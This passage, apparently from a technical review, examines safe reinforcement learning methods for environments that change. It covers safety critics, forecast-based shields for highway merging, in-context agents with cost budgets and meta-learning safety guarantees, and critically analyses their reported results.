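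None of these tasks changes during training, and such a change could make USC's uncertainty measure unreliable. The measure depends on the records in the buffer, so uncertainty is low for a corridor that the robot has crossed a thousand times. If the floor becomes slippery and the robot's sensors don't show it, the uncertainty stays low. Measures of this kind are much better at detecting unfamiliar situations than changed outcomes in familiar ones.

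Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use uncertainty to decide when to call the recovery policy. Their critic outputs four numbers for each action: m, ν, α and β. The first gives the predicted risk, and the other three give the uncertainty

σ² = β / (ν(α − 1)),

where ν stands for the amount of evidence. With ten times the evidence, the uncertainty is a tenth as large. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold. Shithil and Liu evaluated SEVI on two simulated manipulation tasks and on a real robot that inserts a USB plug, under both familiar and shifted conditions. Unsafe events were 13.4% to 57.1% less frequent than with recovery methods that consider only predicted risk.

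SEVI's shifted conditions come closer to testing a switch than USC's benchmarks do, but its recovery policy learns in advance from human demonstrations. If the robot's dynamics change, high uncertainty may trigger a policy that has learned to recover only under the old dynamics. If the goal changes, the robot has to pass through unfamiliar states to reach the new one, and high uncertainty in those states can trigger the recovery policy before the robot has learned anything there.

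In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained an ensemble of critics to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for the next H steps. The agent gives more weight to the most pessimistic critics and slightly corrects risky actions instead of handing over control. This reduced falls when the researchers added noise to the actions, pushed the robot or changed the terrain. With a longer horizon H, the critics caught more slow-developing falls but were harder to train and could become too conservative under changed conditions.

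Ju and colleagues store unsafe examples in a separate buffer and include a fixed share of them in every update, so the critic can still recognize a fall after the policy improves and falls become rare. This would help if old conditions returned after a switch. But if the switch had made an old danger harmless, the same examples would lead the critic to keep classifying it as unsafe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) shows the value of training a critic in advance. Its agent drives through a simulated town and chooses between options, which are manoeuvres that last several steps. The agent had almost no violations with a pre-trained critic. When the critic instead learned during the task, the agent had 83% to 87% fewer violations than two agents without this kind of shield. One hazard, the area around a school, is off-limits only during school hours.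 The critic makes separate predictions for school hours and other times, so this change requires no relearning.

A good critic is of limited use if the recovery policy fails. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method for training a task policy alongside a recovery policy that may fail often. The paper describes this as the setting where safety and reward are hardest to balance. Its experiments are all in simulation and keep the recovery policy frozen. After a switch in dynamics, the recovery policy of any of the agents above could start to fail often, even if it worked well before. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that an agent with a reliable critic but a poor recovery policy could call a human supervisor instead. After a switch, this would work only for the dangers that the critic still recognises.

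## Predicting the change: highway merging in shifting traffic

A safety critic or shield that learns from data can adapt only after the change, and the agent may commit its first violations while collecting that data. If changes follow a pattern, the agent could instead forecast the next one and become more careful before it arrives. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, showed that forecasting can help an agent maintain its reward. Their agent, LILAC, summarises each episode's hidden conditions, such as wind or a robot's payload, in a few numbers called a context. A recurrent network then predicts the next episode's context from earlier ones. In one task, a robot arm had to reach an unseen target that moved around a circle by a fixed angle after every episode. LILAC kept its reward high, while standard agents settled on an average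 behaviour. The method assumes that conditions never change during an episode.

Tomashevskiy applied this idea to safety in a series of papers in 2026. The first, a survey titled *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, suggested limiting how long an agent takes to adjust, in addition to the usual constraints. The adjustment-speed paper, from July, turns that suggestion into an algorithm and measures violations by time since the last switch.

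### Comparing the coming change with past recoveries

The agent in Tomashevskiy's method first estimates the current context κ̂ₜ from a window of recent transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The network that does this learns to produce contexts that help predict the next state and that stay similar while conditions stay the same. A second network forecasts the context ten updates ahead. The size of the expected change is the distance between the two:

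Aₜ = ‖κ̂ₜ₊₁₀ − κ̂ₜ‖.

The agent compares this with a capacity C, calibrated on earlier training. A past shift counts as recovered if the average violation rate over the next 1,000 steps stayed within a tolerated level. C is a high quantile of the sizes of the recovered shifts, so it is close to the largest shift from which the agent has recovered safely. The ratio is

ρₜ = Aₜ / (C + ε),

where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A shield blocks any action whose predicted risk exceeds the threshold

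τₜ = τ₀ − s · max(0, ρₜ − 1),

where τ₀ is the normal threshold and s sets how strongly it tightens.

For example, let C = 0.8, τ₀ = 0.30 and s = 0.2. If the forecast shift is 0.6, the ratio is 0.75 and the threshold stays at 0.30. If the forecast shift is 1.2, the ratio is 1.5 and the threshold falls to 0.20, so the shield now blocks an action with a predicted risk of 0.25. If the forecast shift is 2.0, the threshold is zero, so the car can take only actions with no predicted risk, or a cautious fallback action if there are none.

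The algorithm can also use the ratio to change what the agent learns, by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is β · max(0, ρₜ − 1) times the predicted risk. It rises when the agent predicts a large change, whereas a Lagrange multiplier rises after costs have exceeded the limit.

The formulas have weaknesses even with perfect forecasts. Distance has no direction, so the threshold tightens as much before dense traffic clears as before sparse traffic thickens. The capacity C also depends only on the shifts the agent recovered from, not on its failures. Suppose the agent recovered from 95 of 100 small shifts and 30 of 100 large ones. Large shifts make up 24% of the recoveries, so a 90% quantile sets C to the size of a large shift. The agent would then treat large shifts as manageable, although it failed on 70% of them.

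The timing is a bigger problem for an agent that has to relearn. If the agent correctly forecasts a single permanent switch, the threshold is tight during the ten updates before it. Once the agent has recognised the new context, the forecast and the current estimate agree, so Aₜ drops to zero and the threshold returns to normal. The policy has barely begun to adapt by then. The shield still enforces the normal threshold, but nothing in the formulas keeps the threshold tighter until the agent has recovered.

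### The merging experiment

The experiment uses highway-env's *Merge*, a simulated driving task. The agent's car is already on the highway and has to keep its speed up while making room for cars joining from a ramp. The agent makes one decision per second. In the default highway-env code, the car starts 30 metres along the road, and the episode ends when it reaches 370 metres or collides. At 20 to 30 metres per second, an episode without a collision allows 12 to 17 decisions.

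Tomashevskiy added several traffic regimes that differ in density, the speed and aggressiveness of other cars, and the noise in the agent's observations. At every step, the regime changes with probability 0.5. The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict the future reward of each available action. Tomashevskiy trained four variants for 20,000 steps with ten random seeds each. The baseline has no safety mechanism, and the other three use the reward penalty, the shield or both.

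The early violation rate is the share of unsafe steps in the 1,000 steps after a switch, averaged over all switches. The tail rate covers steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch. The peak rate is the highest share in any 1,000 consecutive steps. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals:

| Variant | Early | Peak | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0690 ± 0.0069 | 0.0840 ± 0.0039 | 0.0698 ± 0.0054 |
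| Penalty only | 0.0560 ± 0.0218 | 0.0415 ± 0.0267 | 0.0598 ± 0.0054 |
| Shield only | 0.0510 ± 0.0118 | 0.0335 ± 0.0167 | 0.0308 ± 0.0064 |
| Full method | 0.0440 ± 0.0103 | 0.0535 ± 0.0098 | 0.0402 ± 0.0031 |

A rate of 0.0690 means 69 unsafe steps per 1,000, or roughly one per episode. The full method reduced the early rate by 36%, and its interval lies clearly below the baseline's. The full method's early-rate advantage over the shield alone is well within the uncertainty, and the shield alone had lower average peak and tail rates. The results therefore support using the shield but give little reason to add the penalty.

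The full method's gain is smallest in the early rate, at 0.0250, compared with 0.0305 for the peak and 0.0296 for the tail. Tomashevskiy, however, writes that the largest gains appear in the early rate.

### Five hundred switches in one window

Traffic has an even chance of switching at every step, so the 1,000 steps after any switch contain about 500 more switches. The early window therefore does not isolate relearning, and the tail window does not show settled behaviour. The baseline's early and tail rates are almost equal, as expected if both windows sample the same constantly changing traffic. The table usefully shows fewer violations under constant change, but it can't show that an agent recovers faster from one switch. Tomashevskiy partly concedes this, noting that more switches may occur within either window and that the measures do not describe recovery from an isolated switch.

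Tomashevskiy also varied the probability of staying in the same regime, up to 0.99. The full method had a lower early rate than the baseline at every setting shown, though the gap varied. Even at 0.99, a 1,000-step window contains about ten switches.

A plot of violations against the time since the latest switch comes closer to measuring violations during relearning. But when the regime changes every other step on average, only one step in 1,024 comes ten or more steps after the latest switch, or about 20 steps in a run of 20,000. That is too few to show how a policy relearns. Tomashevskiy attributes the plot's spikes to bursts of violations, but the lack of data beyond the first few steps after a switch would also produce spikes there.

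The rapid switching also undermines the method's inputs. If Tomashevskiy calibrated C in the same traffic, each "recovery" was an average over about 500 later switches, so it depended little on the size of the shift that started the window. And if a switch is equally likely to lead to any of the other regimes, the regime ten steps ahead is practically independent of the current one, so the best forecast is an average over all regimes, and Aₜ mostly measures how unusual the current traffic is.

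Two rows of the table also contradict the definitions. The peak is the highest rate in any 1,000-step window, so an average over such windows can't exceed it. Yet the shield-only variant has an early rate of 0.0510 and a peak of 0.0335, and the penalty-only variant's early and tail rates are both above its peak. At least one measure must be defined differently than stated, so comparing methods on the same measure is safer than comparing one measure with another.

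Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the paper has no complete analysis of task performance. Without the rewards, a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from driving slowly or braking often.

A direct test would change the traffic once, at a known step. *Tracking Drift* (2026) measures how long reward takes to recover after abrupt changes. A safety test could similarly measure the time to recovery and the cumulative violation. A survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), also lists the precision, recall and delay of change detection as measures. For this method, these would show whether the threshold tightened before real switches or at random. Tomashevskiy's code logs the forecast errors, but the paper does not report them.

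### LILAC+ and the remaining cost budget

Tomashevskiy introduced a broader method, LILAC+, in May 2026. It allows the car to take only actions that satisfy three types of limits. Context-based limits set the required gap, time to collision and closing speed according to current and forecast traffic. Adaptation-speed limits tighten these requirements when the forecast shift per step exceeds the agent's estimated capacity to adapt. LILAC+ estimates this capacity as the largest recent shift after which the safety layer again found allowed actions without using its fallback. The safety layer may find such actions even if the policy has not relearned anything, so the estimate does not measure relearning.

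The third limit converts a cost budget for the whole episode into a threshold for each step. With B units of budget and N steps left, the threshold is

τₜ = B / (N + ε) × 1 / (1 + aR + b · max(0, ρₜ − 1)),

where R is the predicted risk from traffic and sensor noise, and a and b are fixed weights. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the basic threshold is 0.1. If the risk term is 0.6 and the adaptation-speed term 0.4, it halves to 0.05.

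The budget rule has its own paper, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), which states that the shield becomes stricter as the budget shrinks. However, the basic threshold B/N falls only after an action has cost more than the shield allowed. An action that costs the full 0.1 leaves 9.9 for 99 steps, which is still 0.1 per step, and a lower-cost action leaves more. The rule keeps the total cost within the budget but allows a large part of it to occur near the end. If the car incurs no cost for 90 steps, the whole budget of 10 remains for the last ten, and a single action at the end could use all of it.

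With all-or-nothing costs, the rule turns the soft limit into a hard one. If a collision costs 1 and the threshold is 0.1, the shield blocks every action it predicts will cause a collision, however much budget is left. Tomashevskiy uses a cost based on the distance to other cars, so the threshold can distinguish degrees of risk.

In the merging task, this shield lowered the collision rate from 0.1119 to 0.0120, averaged over four levels of traffic change. The separate levels give a less favourable picture:

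| Traffic change | DQN | With the budget shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1000 | 0.0005 |
| Mild | 0.1231 | 0.0084 |
| Average | 0.1992 | 0.0191 |
| High | 0.0254 | 0.0198 |

At the highest level of change, the reduction was only 22%. The unshielded agent also had its lowest collision rate at that level, with a standard deviation of 0.083, so chance may explain much of this result. Even so, the 89% average reduction comes almost entirely from traffic that changed less.

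Tomashevskiy tested the complete LILAC+ on merging under strong traffic changes, with 30 runs from ten seeds:

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 165.10 ± 15.05 | 177.56 ± 8.87 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 ± 0.09 | 119.48 ± 2.74 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 ± 0.01 | 109.70 ± 1.21 |

Fixed limits, which don't adjust to the changing traffic, already prevented 97% of the violations. LILAC+ had 67% fewer violations than fixed limits but lost another 8% of the reward. Its reward was 38% below the unconstrained agent's, so the paper's description of it as "competitive" fits only the comparison with fixed limits.

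The standard deviations are probably so small because the result for each run was itself an average. Tomashevskiy defines the violation count as a number of time steps, and whole numbers that average 1.55 must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.5. If the results were averages, ±0.01 is a poor measure of how much violations vary from one drive to the next.

### When the forecast is wrong or the change is sudden

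In the LILAC+ experiment, the agent's detector read the current traffic regime directly from the simulator, so the context-based limits could change as soon as the traffic did. A real car would have to infer the change from the movement of other vehicles, and until then it would keep using the limits for the old traffic.

The forecast offers little protection against a sudden change. LILAC+ predicts the most likely sequence of regimes from past transitions, with a built-in bias toward no change. If each regime has a 0.9 probability of lasting to the next step, the most likely next regime is always the current one, so the forecast shift is zero and the adaptation-speed limit does not tighten before the switch. When there is a false alarm, the car gives up reward to prepare for traffic that never comes. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the safety properties may fail if the forecast is inaccurate,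 if an abrupt change falls outside the predictor's experience, or if no safe fallback exists.

A follow-up from September makes some allowance for forecast errors. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tomashevskiy draws a region around each forecast, with a size based on past errors, and requires the car to keep a safe distance under every context in that region. The traffic changes only between episodes, which gives the agent time to identify it. These are the results when the regime persists to the next episode with probability 0.70, averaged over two learning algorithms with three seeds each:

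| Variant | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed limit | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Limit based on current context | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| With forecast, no error margin | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| With forecast and error margin | 0.21% | 11.73 |

The forecast alone reduced collisions by 0.71 percentage points, and adding a margin for forecast errors reduced them by another 1.82 points. A similar margin around the current context might have worked as well without a forecast, but Tomashevskiy did not test that. The full method also reduced the DQN agent's collisions from 5.55% to 0.21% in traffic that never changed. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using a shield that accounts for several possible kinds of traffic.

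By the accompanying theorem, the car keeps its safety margin for the next n steps with probability at least 1 − α − nq. Here α is the chance that the true context lies outside the region, and q is the chance at each step that the car has less room than predicted. With α = 1%, q = 0.1% and n = 10, the chance of losing the margin within ten steps is at most 2%. The region, like the error margin in Kwon and colleagues' shield, comes from conformal prediction, so a switch can make α wrong. Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, warns that this kind of calibration gives safety guarantees that collapse once the environment differs from the one that supplied the data.

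An agent can also do without a forecast and react to its own prediction errors. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, developed a filter that switches to a learned backup policy when the task policy's next action might be unsafe. After each step, the filter checks whether its safety prediction was too optimistic by more than the current margin. It then adjusts the error rate αₜ that determines the margin:

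αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ),

where α is the target rate, η is the learning rate, and errₜ is 1 after such an error and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1, the same starting value and η = 0.05, three errors in a row bring αₜ to −0.035. The filter then hands control to the backup policy, whatever the task policy proposes.

Such an error need not be a violation. The filter can become more conservative after an overly optimistic but harmless prediction, so it may detect a sudden change before the first accident. The guarantee still covers only the long run. With these settings, 180 steps without an error would raise αₜ from 0.1 to 1. A sudden switch could then cause up to 23 errors in a row before αₜ falls below zero and forces the filter to use the backup policy. In tests on a simulated car and a Safety Gymnasium task, Huriot and colleagues found fewer violations than with a fixed threshold, especially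 in conditions unlike the training data. They do not guarantee that the backup policy is safe, and a change in dynamics could make it as outdated as the task policy.

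## Training in advance to adapt within a cost limit

An agent can also prepare for changes it can't forecast by practising beforehand on many related tasks, usually in simulation, where violations do no harm. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning. MESA used it to pre-train a safety critic, but its agent still had to update its networks after the change and learn its task from scratch. The agents below learn more in advance. Some adapt from their recent history without updating their weights, which avoids the slow relearning. Others start a new task with a policy that is already safe on every task the designer expects, and gradually move away from it.

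### A network that reads its past episodes

In in-context reinforcement learning, the policy is a sequence model, often a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its input includes the states, actions and rewards of earlier episodes. The weights stay fixed after training, and the agent's behaviour changes because this history grows. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added costs to the history and a cost limit to the objective. The weights should

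maximise E[ Σₖ G(τₖ) ] subject to E[ G_c(τₖ) ] ≤ d for every episode k,

where G and G_c are the total reward and cost of episode τₖ on a new task. The limit applies separately to each episode from the first one on, so a cautious tenth episode can't make up for a reckless first one. It is still a limit on an average, taken over many runs.

Moeini and colleagues train their agent, SCARED, with a single multiplier for all episodes. The penalty applies only to the amount by which each episode exceeds the limit, and the multiplier rises with the excess of the worst episode. They prove that if this procedure converges, it converges to a solution of the constrained problem. The proof doesn't show that the trained network will stay within its limit on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

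### Distilling a careful teacher

Algorithm distillation trains a transformer to imitate whole learning histories, from the first episodes to the last, so that the network learns how to improve. Safe AD, the version with costs, originally imitated PPO-Lagrangian. It failed on the running robots, where its return was negative in every episode.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, replaces PPO-Lagrangian with a hand-designed teacher that first searches for what is hidden in a task and then exploits it. In DarkRoom, a 13 × 13 grid, a goal and 50 obstacles are hidden. At each cell the teacher tries a new move with probability

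0.1 + 0.9 × B/B_max,

where B is the cost budget left in the episode and B_max is 15. With the full budget it always explores, and with 3 units left it does so 28% of the time. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. Once it has found the goal, it takes the shortest known path without obstacles.

In the HalfCheetah and Ant tasks, the hidden part is a speed limit. The teacher runs a little faster every 25 steps until the first cost reveals the limit. The teacher has to break the limit to find it, so the budget restricts how much cost it may incur in doing so.

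The teacher's budget varies from history to history so that the network can learn how to act when little is left. When all the histories started with the maximum budget, Safe AD's average cost in DarkRoom was about 0.8 higher per episode and its return was lower. In the other environments, cost rose in some and fell in others.

At each step the trained network receives the history, the reward it should still earn and the budget it has left. Its training windows cover 100 steps in DarkRoom (a little over three episodes) and 400 steps with the running robots (two episodes), so it was never trained to use older experience.

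### Setting the multiplier during deployment

The same paper adds a Lagrange multiplier that works on the frozen network. The resulting agent, A-Lag, has a second output ĉ(a) that predicts the immediate cost of each action, and it chooses actions with probability proportional to

π(a) · exp(−λĉ(a)).

After an episode with cost C and starting budget B₀, the multiplier changes to

λ + λ_max (C − B₀)/B_max,

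cut off at 0 and λ_max. This is the usual multiplier update with a ceiling. To set the ceiling, the researchers tried fixed multipliers on the training tasks and took the largest one up to which the return stayed above 75% of its value without a multiplier.

In CarGoal, where a simulated car that cannot sense hazards looks for a goal, λ_max is 10 and B_max is 50. Suppose the budget is 20 and the first episode costs 45. Then λ rises from 0 to 5. If two actions were equally likely before and one has a predicted cost 0.4 higher, in the scaled units of ĉ, that action's probability drops from 50% to 12%. If the second episode costs 10, λ falls to 3.

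A-Lag can make this correction after one episode, whereas each update in the DoggoButton1 experiments took about thirteen episodes. On the training tasks, the average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of the ceiling, then declined slowly. The peak came within the first three episodes in four of the five environments and around the tenth in DarkRoom. Since λ starts at zero, it offers no protection in the first episode.

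### Violations and return by episode

On the test tasks, A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost fell after the first episode in every environment. In DarkRoom and the navigation tasks, PointGoal and CarGoal, its return rose over the episodes while its cost fell. With the running robots, the cost dropped sharply in the second episode, but the HalfCheetah's return also dropped, and the Ant's kept declining. Safe AD's violation rate on the Ant also fell in the second episode, but then rose again, while A-Lag's stayed low.

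The table gives averages over three training runs. Each cell lists results for Safe AD, A-Lag with its multiplier held at zero, and A-Lag, in that order. The return is the average over the last three episodes, and the other columns cover all episodes.

| Task (episodes) | Final return | Episodes over budget | Excess cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (50) | 0.894 / 0.877 / 0.832 | 22.9% / 20.9% / 18.0% | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.39 |
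| PointGoal (20) | 0.173 / 0.156 / 0.164 | 13.9% / 13.9% / 13.7% | 4.20 / 4.24 / 3.88 |
| CarGoal (20) | 0.489 / 0.506 / 0.461 | 20.7% / 20.1% / 16.4% | 5.84 / 5.72 / 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah (10) | 206.7 / 220.9 / 218.5 | 12.3% / 18.2% / 15.8% | 2.46 / 2.20 / 1.99 |
| Ant (10) | 350.9 / 289.0 / 286.4 | 35.6% / 21.0% / 18.4% | 2.17 / 1.56 / 2.23 |

Over a whole deployment, the cumulative violation in CarGoal was about 117 for Safe AD and 80 for A-Lag. On the Ant it was about 22 for both, because A-Lag exceeded its budget half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much (about 12 instead of 6).

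The middle figures show A-Lag's results without the multiplier's effect (λ = 0). With that setting, A-Lag trains its policy in the same way as Safe AD, so the Ant's drop from 35.6% to 21.0% probably comes from variation between training runs. The multiplier then lowered the rate to 18.4% but raised the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. The excess cost may have risen because ĉ predicts only the next step's cost, which could lead the agent to avoid a small cost now and run into a larger one later. The multiplier helped most in CarGoal, where it cut the excess cost by 30%.

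A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD also depends on the training data. The researchers varied the share of histories from a strong and a weak expert, and A-Lag had the lower average cost in 16 of 25 combinations. On the Ant with only weak experts, A-Lag's cost was 18.95 and Safe AD's was 6.15.

### Compared with agents that update their weights

*Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) instead presents an agent, SafeMeta, that updates its policy's weights on the new task, using a formula designed to satisfy the constraint at every adaptation step. In experiments by Moeini and colleagues, SafeMeta earned high returns with the running robots but did not reduce its violations from episode to episode, while SCARED's cost fell. A second weight-updating agent, which learned an easily adaptable starting policy with a penalty on cost, achieved neither safety nor high reward.

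In the November 2026 results, SafeMeta's return with the running robots stayed near 210 across episodes, and its average cost stayed near 2.5. That looks about as good as A-Lag's return of 218.5 and cost of 3.59 on the HalfCheetah. But SafeMeta's figures come from a preliminary study with a different protocol, so they don't show which approach is safer.

An agent can also react within an episode. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a shield to the frozen SCARED policy. The shield predicts the cost of the rest of the episode after each candidate action and compares it with the remaining budget. If it predicts that an action would exceed the budget by 2 units, it divides that action's weight by e², or about 7. The agent can still choose the action, so this shield is weaker than one that blocks it.

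On the Ant, the shield lowered the average cost from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised the return from 248 to 324. In the two navigation tasks, the shielded agent at first had higher costs than SCARED. From the third episode in one task and the second in the other, its costs were lower than SCARED's by 25% and 20% respectively. Over whole deployments, averaged across many budgets, the reductions were only 2.1% and 1.0%. Early episodes matter most after a switch, and the violations in them apparently cancelled most of the later reduction.

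### Caution before the first bad episode

In the first episode, the agent has little or no history to learn from. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) makes the agent's caution depend on its uncertainty about the task. The agent keeps a probability for each possible task and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every step. Its safety critic takes the physical state and these probabilities as input and predicts the chance of never entering an unsafe state.

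Suppose a robot is on a floor that is dry with probability 0.9 and icy with probability 0.1. Braking late is always safe on a dry floor and safe 20% of the time on ice, so it is safe with probability 0.92 overall. The robot slips on 5% of steps on a dry floor and 60% on ice. If it slips once, the probability of ice rises to 0.57, and the probability that braking late is safe falls to 0.54. The robot becomes more careful without a violation or a weight update. In practice, a neural network approximates these probabilities because exact updates take too much computation for complex tasks.

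### A policy that is safe on every candidate task

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, give a safety guarantee that covers the whole adaptation period. Their algorithm first draws many tasks in simulation and keeps a smaller set, chosen so that almost any new task will be very close to one in the set. For each task in the set, it computes a nearly optimal policy and records its expected reward and cost. It also computes one safe policy that stays within the cost limit by a margin on all these tasks. One way to find this policy is to repeatedly improve it on the task where it currently violates the limit most.

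On the real task, the algorithm begins with the safe policy and takes the stored policy with the highest expected reward as its candidate. Before each episode, it picks the candidate with probability α and the safe policy otherwise. If the measured rewards or costs differ from the recorded values by more than random variation plus a small tolerance, the algorithm discards the candidate and tries the next one. If they agree for long enough, it raises α, which approaches 1 exponentially fast.

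For example, let the limit be 10, the safe policy's cost 6 and the candidate's cost possibly as high as 50. The mixture meets the limit if

(1 − α) × 6 + α × 50 ≤ 10,

so α can be at most 1/11. This also shows what "safe" means here. The mixture costs 10 on average, but one episode in eleven could cost 50. Counted episode by episode, the average excess is 3.6, even though every policy that the algorithm uses satisfies its constraint.

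The theorem states that, with high probability, every policy used on the new task meets its limit in this average sense. It also bounds the reward lost over K episodes, compared with the best policy, by a quantity of order

√(𝒞K) / ((1 − γ)²ξ) + εK / ((1 − γ)³ξ),

up to logarithmic factors. Here 𝒞 is the number of tasks needed to cover almost the whole task distribution, ε is how close a new task must be to one of them, and ξ is the safe policy's margin below the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that no algorithm can learn from substantially fewer samples on the hardest problems of this kind.

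The result depends on three assumptions. The new task must come from the same distribution as the training tasks. A single policy must be safe on all of them, which is easy for a robot that can stand still but harder for a car that is merging. Finally, the covering must be very fine, with ε at most 1/1,538 when γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1. If tasks differ in one setting between 0 and 1, and the distance between tasks is the difference in that setting, covering the range takes about 770 tasks. With three such settings, it takes about 450 million.

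The experiment is much smaller. An agent crosses a 7 × 7 grid to a goal, and each move has some probability of being random. This probability, the noise level, varies between tasks from 0 to 0.5. A short route between unsafe cells is best when there is little noise, but as noise increases, a longer route along the edge of the grid becomes best. Since a policy that is safe at the highest noise level is also safe at all lower ones, the researchers used the best policy for a noise level of 0.5 as their safe policy.

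All four algorithms stayed within the limit on the ten test tasks. They all started with the same safe policy, including two that had no training phase of their own, so the experiment shows that a safe start works for several learning rules. The new algorithm learned faster, losing about 50% less reward while learning than the best alternative. SafeMeta, one of the other three, stayed safe here but did worse on the running robots. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that Xu and Zhu's guarantee assumes the test task is known, which may explain the difference.

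### Bounds that average over tasks

An earlier guarantee covers much less of the adaptation period. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that arrive one after another. On each task, a standard constrained algorithm trains for M steps and returns a policy π̂ₜ. A second algorithm uses the results to choose the starting policy and learning rate for the next task. After T tasks, the average violation is

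(1/T) Σₜ ( E[J_C(π̂ₜ)] − dₜ ),

and they prove that it is at most of order

(1/√M) · √( 1/√T + E/T + D² ).

E is the accumulated error from using imperfect policies. D² measures how far the learned policies are, on average, from the best common starting point. Adding tasks shrinks the first term, but D² remains if the tasks differ a lot. Halving the bound then takes four times as many training steps on each task.

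This is a signed sum, so tasks that end below their limits can cancel out one that ends far above. The sum counts only the policy returned at the end of each task, so an agent could exceed its limit throughout the M training steps and still satisfy the bound. Ni and Kamgarpour's theorem covers every policy the agent uses while learning.

In experiments on Frozen Lake and on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, Khattar and colleagues' agent reached high reward and low violations sooner than agents that started from an average of old policies or from a random policy. A later paper, *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025), treats choosing the starting point as its own reinforcement learning problem, with the current task as the state and the next starting point as the action.

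### Tasks outside the training range

All of these methods rely on the new task resembling the training tasks. For example, in Li and colleagues' exact version, Bayes' rule keeps a task at probability zero if it starts there, whatever the agent observes. In the gridworld, a noise level of 0.6 would be outside the range for which the safe policy was computed. Ni and Kamgarpour leave such shifts to future work.

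Moeini and colleagues trained SCARED with goals and obstacles mostly near the centre of the map, then tested it with them mostly near the edge. SCARED's cost still fell as its history grew, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. The November 2026 tests of Safe AD and A-Lag used the same kind of shift in DarkRoom, PointGoal and CarGoal. Both agents improved over the episodes, but A-Lag still exceeded its budget in 14% to 18% of them.

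The tests differed from training, but only to a limited extent. When the researchers placed training obstacles in the later version of DarkRoom, they gave a cell six squares from the centre about a twentieth of the centre's weight, so obstacles near the edge were rare but did occur. The robots moved as they had in training, and an obstacle near the edge is no different from one at the centre. For the HalfCheetah and the Ant, the speed limits were new but came from the training range. These tests did not include a weakened motor or a missing leg.

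They also began every new task with an empty history and, for A-Lag, a multiplier of zero. After an unannounced switch, the history would still describe the old task. If a running robot's speed limit dropped, a network with a 400-step window would still see evidence from old episodes that the old speed was safe, for up to two more episodes. The multiplier would rise only after the first costly episode. A designer who knew about the switch could clear the history, but no experiment here tests what happens if it isn't cleared.

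## Long-run guarantees: what violation bounds allow after a switch

Ni and Kamgarpour could guarantee safety throughout adaptation because they assumed that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. Another branch of theory drops that assumption and lets the rewards, costs and dynamics change in any way, as long as their total change over a run is limited. Its theorems cover the switch itself, whereas CPO's bound compares two policies in a fixed environment. But the guarantees are weaker, usually an upper bound on the violation summed over the whole run.

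### A theorem for CMDPs that change

Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, study an agent that runs M episodes of H steps. Reward and cost are between 0 and 1 at each step. (They require a "utility" to stay above a threshold, which is the same problem if cost is one minus utility.) In each episode m the reward, the cost, the dynamics and the limit d_m may all be new, but the agent knows d_m. Two sums measure how it does:

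dynamic regret = Σₘ ( Jₘ(best policy for episode m) − Jₘ(πₘ) ),

violation = max( 0, Σₘ ( J_C,ₘ(πₘ) − dₘ ) ).

The "best policy" earns the most reward within that episode's limit. Static regret compares the agent with one policy for the whole run. Dynamic regret is more demanding because, from the first episode after a switch, it compares the agent with a policy that already suits the new conditions.

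The variation budget B measures how much the problem changes. One part, B_Δ, sums the differences in rewards, costs and transition probabilities between consecutive episodes, and the other, B_π, sums the changes in the best policy. If the environment is constant except for a few switches, each switch adds at most an amount proportional to H. A slow drift can add as much to B as one sudden jump.

The algorithm is a Lagrangian method, which theorists call primal-dual because it updates both the policy and the multiplier. In each episode it updates the policy by the rule

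π(a | s) ← π(a | s) · exp( α(Q_R(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a)) ), rescaled to sum to 1,

and applies the usual update to λ, which it keeps between 0 and a cap.

The estimates Q_R and Q_C are deliberately optimistic. An action the agent has rarely tried gets a bonus that makes its reward look higher and its cost lower, so that the agent explores it. A pessimistic safety critic such as MESA's does the opposite.

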